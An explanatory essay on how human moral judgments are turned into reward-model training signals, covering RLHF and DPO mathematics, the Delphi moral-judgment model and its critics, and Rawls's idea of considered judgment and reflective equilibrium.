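# Using Human Moral Judgments to Train Reward Models

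## How a moral judgment becomes a training signal

A reward model is a program that gives an AI system's output a numerical score predicting how people would judge it. Companies that build chatbots use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators, the people whose answers the company collects as training data, compare the chatbot's replies and choose between them. A reward model learns to predict their choices, and the company trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Many of the comparisons concern clarity or layout, but some require moral judgments about whether a reply helps someone do harm, deceives, or gives advice that would be wrong to follow.

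Researchers developed the method in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games, and later used it to train language models to summarise text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI extended it to a broad range of written requests. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues described a version built at Anthropic. They expected human feedback to help most where people have complex intuitions that are easy to voice but hard to turn into rules. Moral questions fit that description well.

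### From the click to the record

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his mother, who has dementia, asks every evening when his father will be home. His father died two years ago, and the man wants to know whether he should tell her so each time. The chatbot drafts two replies. Reply A advises him to tell her the truth gently every time, because she has a right to it. Reply B advises him to say that his father isn't home just now and encourage her to talk about him. An annotator who has never met the family reads both replies and selects A.

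Bai and colleagues had workers chat with a model that gave two replies at each turn, and pick the more helpful and honest one. In a separate red-teaming task, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The team largely let workers rely on their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers could also mark how strongly they preferred a reply, but the team used this only to discard the weakest preferences, and weighted the rest equally.

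At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine replies at a time. They then split each ranking into pairs, so nine replies yielded 36 pairs. Lambert reports in *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF that almost everyone still reduces rankings to a chosen and a rejected reply before training.

The dataset includes the prompt, the chosen reply and the rejected reply, but not the annotator's reason for the choice, any hesitation about it, or any wish that the chatbot had offered something else.

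### From the record to a score

To make a reward model, builders take a language model and replace its final layer, which normally produces the next word, with one that outputs a single number. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) uses this design, as OpenAI did in 2022.

The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects that number to the click. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers one option to the other. With r_A and r_B as the scores of the two replies:

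P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the reply that the annotator in fact chose:

loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred)

Before training, the reward model might give both replies about the mother the same score. The probability that someone prefers A is then 0.50, and the loss is 0.69. Because the annotator chose A, training raises r_A relative to r_B. Once A leads by 1, the probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If another annotator then clicks B, the loss on that click is 1.31 and training narrows the gap. The push on the gap equals one minus the probability the model gave to the annotator's choice, so an expected click on A has less effect (0.27) than a surprising click on B (0.73).

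If 100 people compare the two replies and 73 choose A, the average loss is lowest when A's score is almost exactly 1 higher than B's. The gap between the scores therefore reflects how opinion was divided. In practice, few prompts get close to 100 answers. In the OpenAI project, most comparisons had a label from only one contractor because of cost, so the reward model had to estimate the division of opinion from choices on similar prompts.

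The scores have no fixed zero point, because adding the same amount to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization*. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a reply is acceptable, since one of two bad replies still scores higher than the other. The gap between two scores also doesn't measure how much is at stake. The best-fitting gap is 2.9 if 95 people in 100 prefer a reply for its tidier layout, but only 0.4 if 60 in 100 prefer a reply because following the other one would mean betraying a friend.

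The formula predicts people's choices reasonably well. Bai and colleagues compared its predicted probabilities with the choices workers made. The two matched closely for a reward model trained only on helpfulness data, while a model also trained on harmlessness data was slightly underconfident. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the choices in the unseen group, compared with 72.4% in the groups they were trained on. Two labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the models predicted a labeler's choices almost as well as another labeler's choices would. These figures don't measure whether the choices were right.

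### From the score to the chatbot's behaviour

Once the reward model exists, training can continue without the annotators. The chatbot writes replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts with no human labels at this stage.

Builders also subtract a penalty when the chatbot drifts from its earlier behaviour, because the reward model is accurate only on text that resembles its training data. Bai and colleagues found significant failures once training pushed towards much higher scores. The quantity that training tries to maximise, averaged over replies, is:

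score − β × log(new probability of the reply / old probability of the reply)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty, which matters a good deal for contested moral questions. In the exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues write out, training multiplies the old odds between two replies by exp(gap/β). Suppose the chatbot originally gave replies A and B equally often, and A now scores 1 point higher. With β at 1, the chatbot gives A 73% of the time, the same share as among the annotators. With β at 0.5, the share is 88%. With β at 0.1, the chatbot gives B about once in 22,000 answers. Real training only approximates this solution, but with a small β it can still turn a 73–27 split among annotators into nearly uniform advice, and the man with the ill mother would almost never see the alternative.

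Direct preference optimisation, proposed by Rafailov and colleagues, trains the chatbot directly on the same comparisons, with no separate reward model or reinforcement-learning stage. It minimises the same loss, but replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the logarithm of the ratio of the chatbot's new probability for a response to its old one.

The shortcut removes an engineering step but doesn't change where the values come from. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) points out that the established methods all depend on human-labelled data or on language models that simulate it.

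### Three different things called "human values"

Datasets of "human values" hold at least three kinds of answer, and they can point in opposite directions.

One kind of moral judgment is a verdict on an action, such as "this is wrong". In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked people to judge short written descriptions of actions, rather than chatbot replies. A simulated agent then chose 1,000 times from ten actions drawn at random from a set of fifty. Its reward was the human morality score of the action it chose, plus a little random noise. Actions with a score below 50 counted as bad.

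To judge that one reply is less harmful than another, a labeler has to guess what a reader will do with the text. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked labelers whether an output was potentially harmful, but stopped because the question required too much speculation about how people would use the output. They instead asked narrower questions, such as whether a reply contained violent content or denigrated a protected group.

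*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the replies people like differ from the replies they judge harmless. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that picks out recurring features in text data, to find how the two replies in each pair differed. They then estimated how each feature correlated with winning or losing, with length held constant. On LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between chatbots' replies, refusing the user's request was associated with a win rate 31 percentage points lower. In HH-RLHF, the dataset from the Anthropic project, complying with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing was associated with a win rate 14 points lower. Movva and colleagues caution that these are correlations, but a reward model learns correlations whether or not they are causal. A reward model trained on both datasets therefore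 receives contradictory signals about refusal. When the researchers relabelled the harmful examples in the LMArena data, the safety score on RewardBench 2, a test for reward models, rose by 37% with no loss of general performance.

The three can differ within one person. The annotator may think it wrong to mislead the mother, but judge reply B less harmful because it spares her grief, and prefer reply A because it is better written. One click records only one of these, depending on the instructions on the screen.

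### Raw and considered judgments

The annotator clicked A on first reading. She thought a son shouldn't deceive his mother, and moved on to the next task. Her answer is a raw judgment, meaning a person's first answer to a moral question, recorded without a step for reflection, more information or revision.

Suppose instead that the annotator first learns more about the case. The mother forgets within the hour, and hears each telling as fresh news of a death. The annotator also has a quiet half-hour to think, and nothing to gain from either answer. She may switch to B, or she may stay with A because she thinks a nightly pretence would damage the relationship between mother and son. Either way, her answer is a considered judgment, which is one made under conditions that favour getting it right, such as calm, relevant knowledge, time and no personal stake.

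The term "considered judgment" comes from the philosopher John Rawls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, he requires that the person judging have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to make the right decision. Other philosophers, including David Lewis, would accept any opinion at the start and then sort opinions through reflective equilibrium, the mutual revision of judgments and principles until they fit.

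Paid annotation meets some of Rawls's conditions better than others. Unlike the man, an annotator who is a stranger to him has no stake in his decision, but she knows less about it because she has only the prompt. How much time she has depends on her terms of work. Bai and colleagues found it easier to encourage high-quality work on a platform where they could pay by the hour, but about 80% of their data came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where workers produced data much faster.

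### What a click has to be

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, identify three assumptions behind using a click as a training target: the person has a preference about the reply, the task captures it, and combining the answers recovers the true signal when people disagree. They accept that this works tolerably where one reply is clearly better than the other, but have doubts about value-laden questions.

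The annotator may never have thought about deceiving people with dementia, but she still has to choose an answer. If she has no view, her answer is what survey researchers call a non-attitude, and the dataset records it the same way as a conviction.

Even if an annotator has a view, the question may fail to capture it. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator takes to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Reply A might win under the first reading and reply B under the second. An annotator who sticks to her own reading will give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would not expose the misunderstanding.

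The human answers that are combined into a training signal often conflict. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. In an earlier project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with each other on only about 60% of four-way comparisons, even though these concerned sentiment and summaries, which are not especially divisive subjects. According to the same paper, a good rating from the people who supplied the training data shows only that the model has learned to match their preferences. Even if everyone agreed, their shared answer might not be the right one to follow. Ouyang and colleagues stated explicitly that they were not claiming that their labelers, their customers or they themselves were the right source of preferences.

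### The choices, in order

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that a builder should first settle what the annotators are for. If they merely extend the designers' own views, a designer who disagrees with the click on A can overrule it. If they supply evidence, she has to weigh it. If they have authority as representatives of the public, she has reason to comply even when she thinks them mistaken. Coyne then names four sets of decisions: selecting annotators, instructing them, validating their answers and aggregating them. With moral judgments there are a few more, and they arise in roughly this order:

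1. Which verdict to record (on an action, on a reply, or a liking), and whether the target is people's first answer or the one they reach on reflection.
2. Whom to ask, and in what words and format.
3. How to test whether the same person would give the same answer again.
4. Whether to offer information, time or discussion before recording the answer.
5. How to combine answers that conflict, for instance by majority or by keeping the share on each side as a soft label.
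6. Whether to train on the answers themselves or on written principles drawn from them.
7. How to check what the trained model has in fact learned.

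## What happened when a model was trained directly on first answers

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI trained Delphi, a language model, to predict how people would judge everyday actions. A user types a phrase such as "helping a friend spread fake news", and Delphi returns a short verdict, in this case "it's bad". Jiang, Hwang and colleagues described the first version in *Delphi* (2021) and opened it to the public as a website. Their revised account, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025), reported further tests and two attempts to repair the model.

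Delphi is a useful example of what a model learns when it is trained on people's first answers. Its team used people's judgments just as earlier projects had recorded them. Delphi gives a verdict on an action rather than a score for a chatbot's reply, so it isn't a reward model, but other researchers have since used it to steer game-playing agents and chatbots.

### Where the 1.7 million judgments came from

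The team assembled its training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from four existing datasets.

| Dataset | Examples in the Norm Bank | What workers supplied | What became the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Rules of thumb about everyday situations, e.g. that running the blender at 5am is rude | The judgment in the rule |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories in which a character keeps or breaks a norm | "Good" for keeping the norm, "bad" for breaking it |
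| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Ratings of whether social media posts were offensive or lewd | "Bad" for posting an offensive or lewd remark |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short first-person scenarios with a clear answer | The verdict on the scenario |

These figures are based on far fewer than 1.7 million human answers. Social Chemistry contains 292,000 rules of thumb, and the team used templates to make multiple examples from a single rule. One rule was that it's okay to change plans if there's a good reason. The team made one example from the action alone and another by turning it into a question. It made two more by adding the situation behind the rule, in which someone was annoyed by a sudden change of plans. All four had the label "It's okay".

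The team also reversed rules automatically. For example, it turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no, it is kind" as the correct response. These variants help a model handle different wordings, but they add no new moral opinions.

Some labels came from tasks in which nobody was asked whether an action was wrong. For Moral Stories, writers received a norm and invented one action that kept it and one that broke it, so an action was labeled "bad" because the writer had been told to break the norm. For Social Bias Frames, the team converted ratings of how offensive a post was into moral judgments about posting it.

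The choice of situations also shaped the data. Social Chemistry drew on an advice column, a collection of short stories and two Reddit forums, including one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. ETHICS is a benchmark with separate parts on justice, duties, virtue, wellbeing and everyday morality. Delphi's training set took only short scenarios from the everyday part of ETHICS, whose creators avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment.

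Jiang and colleagues had no access to the original annotators but describe them as mainly educated, white crowdworkers in the United States, based on the demographic details in the source papers.

### What Delphi learned to do

The team started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that had already had extra training on common-sense questions. Moral judgments often depend on common-sense knowledge. For example, you need to know something about electricity to see why it is wrong to ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin.

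Delphi then learned two tasks from the Norm Bank. Given an action, it outputs a class (good, bad or discretionary, meaning up to the individual) and a short phrase such as "it's rude". Given a moral statement, it agrees or disagrees and adds its own judgment. For example, it answers "women cannot be scientists" with "no, women can". Training minimises the same kind of loss used for a reward model, here applied to the human answer for each situation.

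The 2021 version also learned to pick the more acceptable of two actions, which is the task closest to a reward model's. The pairs came from a fifth dataset, SCRUPLES. Delphi ranked 77.9% of unseen pairs correctly, compared with about 52% for always giving the more common answer. Its score was well below its results on single actions, though it had only about 24,000 pairs to learn from. The 2025 paper omits this task.

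### How closely it matched people's answers

On examples held back from training, Delphi matched the crowdworkers' judgments 92.8% of the time. That score depends a good deal on how the judgments are grouped, because the team usually merges "good" and "discretionary" into one positive class. With two classes, the 2021 version of Delphi classified 92.6% of unseen actions correctly, while always choosing the more common class would have scored about 66%. With three classes, it classified only 79.6% correctly, so many of its errors were confusions between good actions and merely permissible ones. A reward model would need to make that distinction to rank several acceptable replies.

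Delphi reached 86.9% agreement when trained on only 0.1% of the examples, or roughly 1,400, and 93.2% when trained on the full set. If this holds elsewhere, a builder could collect far fewer judgments and take more care with each. However, these averages could hide results on rare or contested cases, where additional data may help most.

Jiang and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021 when they trained Delphi and the original T5-11B on the ETHICS benchmark. Delphi scored slightly higher on everyday morality (95.2% to 94.7%) and slightly lower on duties (84.9% to 85.4%). The 2025 paper reports relative gains of between 2.5% and 100.9% over the comparison models with 100 training examples per task. The Norm Bank seems to help most when labels for the new task are scarce.

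The researchers also wrote 259 situations by adding context to simple actions. For example, Delphi labels killing a bear "wrong", killing a bear to save a child "okay", and killing a bear to please a child "wrong". In this test, added context always moved Delphi's verdict in the same direction as it moved people's. When the size of the shift also had to match, agreement fell to 74.5%. The results are good evidence that Delphi had not simply memorised which verbs are bad.

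Delphi did worse on questions that people had chosen because they were tricky. The 2021 team collected 2,160 of these from crowdworkers and from early use of the website, and Delphi classified 84.3% correctly. That figure may be too high, because the answer key started from Delphi's own answers. Workers accepted those they found plausible, and the researchers corrected the rest. Delphi's mistakes included labelling it rude to run a blender at 3pm as well as at 3am. Another, reported in the 2025 paper, was labelling eating with the left hand in India "normal", although many people there consider it unclean.

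In the 2025 paper, OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, scored 60.2% without examples and 82.8% with them, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without examples. Jiang and colleagues concluded that general training and alignment alone don't enable a model to fully predict people's moral judgments. But the comparison was uneven, because Delphi had trained on more than a million examples labelled in the same way as the test. A few examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 22 points, so part of GPT-4's shortfall may have come from unfamiliarity with the Norm Bank's labels. Both OpenAI models are several generations old, and their scores don't show what current models can do.

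### The human-rights test

A high average can hide errors about particular groups of people. To find these errors, the researchers wrote 38 templates based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and inserted 213 identities into each. This produced 8,094 prompts, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They assumed that everyone has every right in the Declaration, and counted any disagreement from Delphi as bias.

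Delphi failed on 1.3% of the prompts (about 105). It made no errors on gender or sexual orientation, but failed on 6.07% of the prompts about socioeconomic groups and 2.96% of those about people from particular continents or regions. The socioeconomic failures concerned wealthy people as well as poor and homeless people. The researchers suggest that people rarely mention privilege except to criticise it, so a model trained on what people write may link the word "wealthy" with disapproval.

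Changing "have the right" to "should have the right" cut the failures to 0.2%, or about 16 prompts. "Have the right" can describe either what people have in practice or what they are owed. Someone may deny that North Koreans have the right to liberty, meaning that their government withholds it, and still believe they are entitled to it. "Should" makes the second reading much more likely.

Several failures of the 2021 version fit this explanation. Delphi's answers were that people from North Korea do not have the right to liberty and that it is "not expected" for a homeless person to have adequate food, clothes and housing. Jiang and colleagues infer that Delphi had learned people's aspirations as well as existing inequalities. A few failures remained under the new wording, including some about homeless people and North Koreans, which they attribute to deeper biases in the data.

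The original 1.3% therefore includes both prejudice and accurate statements about an unjust world. This partly defends Delphi, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to train on such answers. If an annotator rejects a sentence because it is false and the model learns that the sentence is morally objectionable, the injustice becomes part of the moral standard the model learns.

### Two repairs

The team first tried to fix Delphi by collecting more crowd judgments on the subjects where it had done badly. The researchers selected 78,131 queries from the public website, about 59,000 of which concerned gender, race or other identities. At least three workers saw each query with Delphi's answer and corrected the answer if they thought it was wrong. The team then trained a new model, Delphi+, on the Norm Bank and the resulting 200,000 question-and-answer pairs.

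Failures on the human-rights test fell from 1.3% to 0.7%, and from 0.2% to 0.1% when the wording included "should". Some of the original errors evidently came from gaps in the data. The researchers chose which questions needed attention, but crowd workers decided the answers, so this method can't correct a prejudice that most of the workers share. Workers who saw Delphi's answer first may also have accepted some doubtful answers.

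The second repair, Delphi-Hybrid, adds written moral rules and works in five steps:

1. GPT-3 rewords the query, and a parser splits it into parts.
2. Delphi gives a separate verdict on the query, each rewording and each part.
3. Another model infers what the action involves, such as killing or pain. Written rules based on ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill", turn those inferences into further verdicts.
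4. The system links the verdicts that conflict logically, which produces a "moral constraint graph".
5. An optimiser chooses which verdicts to keep, and the majority of those decides the answer.

The query "mass genocide for greater good" shows why the team wanted this. Delphi on its own labelled it neutral, but labelled two rewordings ("in order to achieve a greater good" and "in the name of the greater good") negative, along with "mass genocide" alone. It labelled "achieve a greater good" positive. The written rules added six negative verdicts, for a total of nine negative, one neutral and one positive.

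The optimiser looks for the selection with the highest total:

total = weights of the verdicts kept + number of conflicts in which at least one verdict is dropped

Delphi's verdicts on the full query and its rewordings have a weight of 3, and all the others have a weight of 1. Dropping the neutral verdict therefore loses 3 points and gains 1 point for each conflict it resolves. The conflicts with the two rewordings would add only 2 points, less than the 3 lost. If the six rule verdicts also conflict with the neutral verdict, dropping it gains 8 points, or 5 after subtracting the 3 lost, so the optimiser removes it and the final answer is negative.

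A simple vote among the eleven verdicts would have given the same answer. The graph adds a record here that a person can inspect, showing which verdict the system dropped and which others that verdict conflicted with. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of morally charged queries from the website, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank.

Someone still has to choose the principles, the words that trigger them and the weights. Jiang and colleagues say they used Gert's principles as a demonstration, not an endorsement, and that other rules could replace them. They modelled Delphi itself on a procedure that Rawls outlined in 1951 for finding patterns in many people's judgments, and they present the hybrid as a step towards reflective equilibrium. But the optimiser overrides a verdict only for a single query. It doesn't revise Delphi or the rules, so the same mistake can recur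 on the next query.

### The case against the whole project

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) responded to the first version of Delphi. They argued that no gain in accuracy would make such a system safe, because predicting moral verdicts from text was the wrong task. They made much the same complaint about ETHICS.

Talat and colleagues argue in part that short phrases leave out details of the real situations they stand for. "Lying to my mother" omits the dementia, the nightly question and the grief that made the earlier example difficult. A user could add those facts, but nobody can say in advance which details a moral decision will require. They also cite an experiment in which people resolved dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

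The 259 situations show that Delphi responds sensibly to context when someone provides it, but not that it can recognise when an important fact is missing. None of its three classes means "I need to know more". The 2021 preprint lists asking clarifying questions among the things a machine might do when judging a situation.

The critics also object that many of Delphi's verdicts aren't moral ones. It labelled drinking soy milk "bad" for someone with a soy allergy, and returned "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee both when pregnant and when Mormon. The soy milk and pregnancy verdicts are about health, and the Mormon one is about a religious rule. In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues defend their broad approach by citing psychologists who see no coherent line between moral norms and social conventions. That is a reasonable defence for including rudeness, but it doesn't cover the soy milk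 verdict, which is prudent advice about a risk only to the drinker.

The average of a crowd's guesses at an ox's weight can come close to the truth because the ox has a weight that someone can check. Talat and colleagues argue that moral questions have no such check, and that opinion at any moment tends to reflect the status quo. They point to past justifications of slavery and to discrimination against Roma people, which most people in some parts of Europe support. A model that perfectly predicted opinion in those places would reproduce the prejudice.

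Delphi does not necessarily report an average. Suppose 60 of 100 workers consider an action wrong and 40 consider it okay. The loss is lowest when the model gives "wrong" a probability of 0.60, but a system that prints only the most likely answer will print "wrong" every time, so users won't learn that 40 workers disagreed.

Jiang and colleagues accept much of this. They expected a model trained on crowd judgments to absorb shared prejudices, so they built the two repairs. They also cite evidence from law, anthropology and psychology that people's moral systems have important similarities, so they have some hope of teaching a machine what people widely agree on. They think starting from many people's judgments leaves less room for the researchers' own values than starting from principles would. The data only partly support that claim, since researchers chose the sources, wrote the templates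 and, in ETHICS, left out the divisive cases.

### Describing and prescribing

The most important dispute is about what a system like Delphi does when it answers. Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as descriptive. They released the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments, without necessarily endorsing them, and say that Delphi isn't ready to serve as an authority on how to live. The 2021 preprint also states that neither the model nor the website is meant to give moral advice.

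Talat and colleagues reply that issuing a moral judgment means saying how things ought to be, whatever the designers intend. They also object that nobody can be held accountable for the result. The crowdworkers no longer control how the system recombines their answers, and a person affected by a verdict has nobody to argue with.

The critics' claim is too broad in one respect. A pollster who reports that 70% of Americans consider an action wrong hasn't condemned it, and a model could make the same kind of report. Delphi instead returns "it's wrong", with no mention of whose opinion that is or how many people share it. Better labelling could fix this part of the problem.

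The descriptive defence is harder to apply to the human-rights test. If Delphi were meant only to predict its annotators' answers, it would fail only when it gave an answer they wouldn't give. The team instead measured it against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and retrained it when it fell short. The team may be right to want a model that affirms poor people's rights whatever the crowd thinks, but that is a view about how the model ought to judge.

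The defence is weakest when another system acts on the predictions. In one experiment, the team had GPT-2, an older language model, generate several continuations of a story and used Delphi to select the most morally positive one. Human raters scored the resulting stories 12.1% to 30.5% higher for prosocial content than stories from the strongest alternatives, with no loss in language quality. Delphi was still predicting what its annotators would say, but its predictions now determined which sentences appeared. A reward model has the same role throughout a chatbot's training, so a builder who trains one on first answers is choosing to make them the standard for the chatbot's behaviour.

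## Deciding whether first answers or reflected ones should be the target

Before collecting answers, the builder of a reward model has to decide whether it should predict what people say at first or what they would say after thinking. Philosophers have faced a similar choice since the 1950s, because testing a moral theory against people's judgments requires deciding which judgments count.

### Rawls's conditions and the crowd's answers

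In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, Rawls (1951) looked for principles that could settle conflicts between people's interests. He proposed to find them in judgments people already make, but counted only the considered judgments of competent judges.

Rawls's competent judge has at least normal intelligence and knows both ordinary facts about the world and the particular facts of the case. She looks for reasons on each side, reconsiders when she hears new ones, and tries to allow for her own prejudices. She can also imagine what each interest means to the person who has it. Rawls doesn't require her to hold any particular moral view, because he wanted to support certain principles by showing that competent judges' verdicts fit them. That argument would be circular if people had to accept the principles to count as competent.

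Competent people also make bad judgments, so Rawls set seven conditions on the judgment itself. The labels from the OpenAI, Anthropic and Delphi projects meet some of those conditions.

| Rawls's condition | Do paid crowd labels meet it? |
|---|---|
| The judge won't suffer for deciding either way | Usually, unless the company rejects work that departs from an expected answer |
| She doesn't stand to gain from the verdict | Yes. Payment per task rewards speed but favours neither answer |
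| The case is a real conflict, preferably an ordinary one that isn't especially difficult | Partly. Some of Delphi's situations came from people's real problems, but writers invented others |
| She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to speak | No. She sees only the text on the screen |
| She feels certain | Seldom known. Bai and colleagues recorded strength of preference and discarded the weakest |
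| Competent judges decide similar cases the same way, at different times | Seldom known. Most comparisons in the OpenAI project had one label |
| She doesn't reach the verdict by systematically applying moral principles | It depends on the instructions. Bai and colleagues largely let workers use their intuitions |

Crowd labels are fairly impartial but poorly informed, and of these requirements, stable verdicts would make a builder discard the most data. Rawls says that if a third of competent judges decide one way, a third decide the opposite way and the rest can't decide, none of their verdicts counts. Pairs of OpenAI's labelers agreed about 73% of the time. If every comparison were equally contested, each labeler would have had an 84% chance of giving the more common answer, and five labelers would all have agreed on about 42% of comparisons. Real comparisons vary in how contested they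 are, so the share could well be higher, but requiring unanimity would still remove the divisive questions, including many on which a company most needs guidance.

Rawls imposed the ban on applying principles because he meant to test principles against the judgments. Companies, by contrast, often write detailed guidelines to make labels more consistent. If an annotator marks down reply B because her instructions forbid any encouragement of deception, the company can't learn from her label whether that instruction is good.

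Rawls next looked for principles that would reproduce the judgments case by case when any competent person applied them. Builders hold a reward model to a similar standard when they check its predictions against held-out labels. But Rawls wanted principles in ordinary language that an average competent person could understand, whereas a reward model gives only a number.

### Revising judgments and principles together

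In the 1999 edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls set aside judgments that people make hesitantly, when upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain. He stressed that the remaining judgments could still be mistaken. He argued that the best account of someone's sense of justice fits the judgments she holds after weighing rival accounts and revising her views where necessary, a state he called reflective equilibrium.

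Suppose the annotator defends reply A with the principle that lying is always wrong, which Knight uses to illustrate the method. This principle conflicts with the judgment that one may lie to save a life, and a person can resolve the conflict by changing either. The annotator is much surer of the judgment than of the word "always", so she changes the principle to say that lying is wrong unless the truth would cause serious harm. She then has to reconsider the mother's case, because hearing of her husband's death every evening might count as serious harm.

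Sometimes people revise the judgment instead of the principle. An earlier entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of rationing medical care by age. Many people at first think this is as unacceptable as rationing by race, because both traits seem morally irrelevant. Then they notice that everyone ages, while people don't change race. If a rule treats the young and the old differently but applies to everyone throughout their lives, it doesn't create the same inequality between persons. Someone who finds this convincing keeps her principle against unequal treatment of persons but drops her judgment that rationing by age is never acceptable.

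In both examples the person compares only cases and principles, a method philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium. Its weakness is that a utilitarian and a libertarian can each make their beliefs fit together and still disagree widely. Wide reflective equilibrium, which Norman Daniels developed in a 1979 paper, adds to the comparison rival moral theories, the arguments for them, and background knowledge from fields such as psychology and economics.

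Daniels also requires the background theories to have support of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the independence constraint. If the annotator believes that comforting lies harm people with dementia only because she already thinks lying is wrong, this belief doesn't support her view. A study that measured patients' distress could support it, because the results wouldn't depend on what she thinks about lying.

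Rawls didn't think anyone could finish the process, since nobody can examine every possible theory and argument. He also left open whether a person has only one equilibrium, and whether her starting point or the course of her reflection affects where she ends up. He wrote that, for the purposes of his book, only the views of the author and the reader counted.

A company can't adopt that last restriction when it trains a chatbot for millions of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the method that comes closer to what the company needs, in which members of the public give verdicts on particular cases and a philosopher does the reflecting. The philosopher may reject some verdicts, but someone who never adjusts a theory to fit them isn't seriously using the method. A company following this version would treat first answers as evidence, and it would have to explain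 them with its proposed standard or give reasons for rejecting them.

### The case for first answers

A builder who keeps first answers has fewer opportunities to introduce personal views, since even a modest filter can change the moral content of the data. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a hypothetical person with far-right commitments who also feels some attraction to equality and liberty, but with little confidence. A builder who discards low-confidence judgments would remove that attraction from the data and keep the far-right commitments.

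First answers also record what people thought before anyone tried to organise their views. The philosopher Catherine Elgin warns that beliefs may fit together only because someone has disregarded whatever didn't fit. A company could produce this sort of agreement by running a reflection exercise with a preferred result in mind. If it keeps the first answers, an auditor can at least see how much people's answers changed and in which direction.

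Discarding hasty answers may also be illegitimate. In one of Coyne's three models, annotators have authority as representatives of the public, so a company that discards their hasty answers resembles an election official who throws out the ballots of people who haven't read the manifestos. If annotators only supply evidence, though, discarding poor evidence is good practice. The objection also requires annotators who represent the public, and about 40 contractors can't represent a chatbot's users around the world.

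### The case against first answers

A person's first answer can depend on things they would consider irrelevant. Suppose 70 in 100 annotators prefer one reply to another when the question comes first in a batch, but only 55 prefer it when the question follows a related one. The best-fitting gap between the two replies' reward scores is 0.85 in the first case and 0.20 in the second. A reward model that never sees the order will learn a mixture of the two gaps, and nobody will know that part of the result came from the question order.

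Adding more annotators won't make up for missing information. If none of them knows that the mother forgets each conversation within the hour, their answers may agree closely because they all lack that fact.

Majorities can also share a prejudice, as Talat and colleagues pointed out, and later majorities may reject it. Gallup found that 4% of American adults approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. But half an hour of reflection in 1958 might not have changed many answers. Much of the shift took decades and a new generation, so it is clearer evidence against making any year's opinion permanent than for a particular way of reflecting.

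Confidence offers little protection, either. A person can be calm, informed, disinterested and quite certain, and still be badly wrong.

### Does reflection change moral judgments?

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001) that people usually reach moral verdicts by quick intuition and find reasons afterwards. Some of his evidence came from interviews with 30 students about stories designed to involve no harm. In one, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, using contraception. Many students condemned them and gave reasons the story had already ruled out, such as the risk of birth defects. When the interviewer pointed this out, they often kept the verdict and admitted they couldn't explain it. Haidt accepted that private reflection can change someone's mind, but thought conversation does so more often.

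These students may have been more reasonable than they looked. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Royzman, Kim and Leeman found that many people who condemned the siblings didn't believe the claim that nobody would be hurt. A person who rejects the facts of a story can have a good reason for rejecting its intended moral. A builder who uses invented cases could repeat the interviewer's mistake of treating doubts about the facts, in this case an annotator's, as an unreasoned moral reaction.

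Paxton, Ungar and Greene used the same story in *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2012). Participants read either a strong or a weak argument in the siblings' defence. The strong argument was that disgust at incest evolved to prevent birth defects, which were not a concern here because the siblings used contraception. It persuaded people more than the weak one only when they had to wait two minutes before answering, not when they could answer at once. In another experiment, people who first did puzzles with tempting wrong answers were more willing to approve of harming one person to save several.

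These experiments suggest that an argument and time to consider it can change a person's verdict, but they don't show that the new verdict was better. Someone who thinks it is wrong to sacrifice one person for several would say that the puzzles made people's judgments worse.

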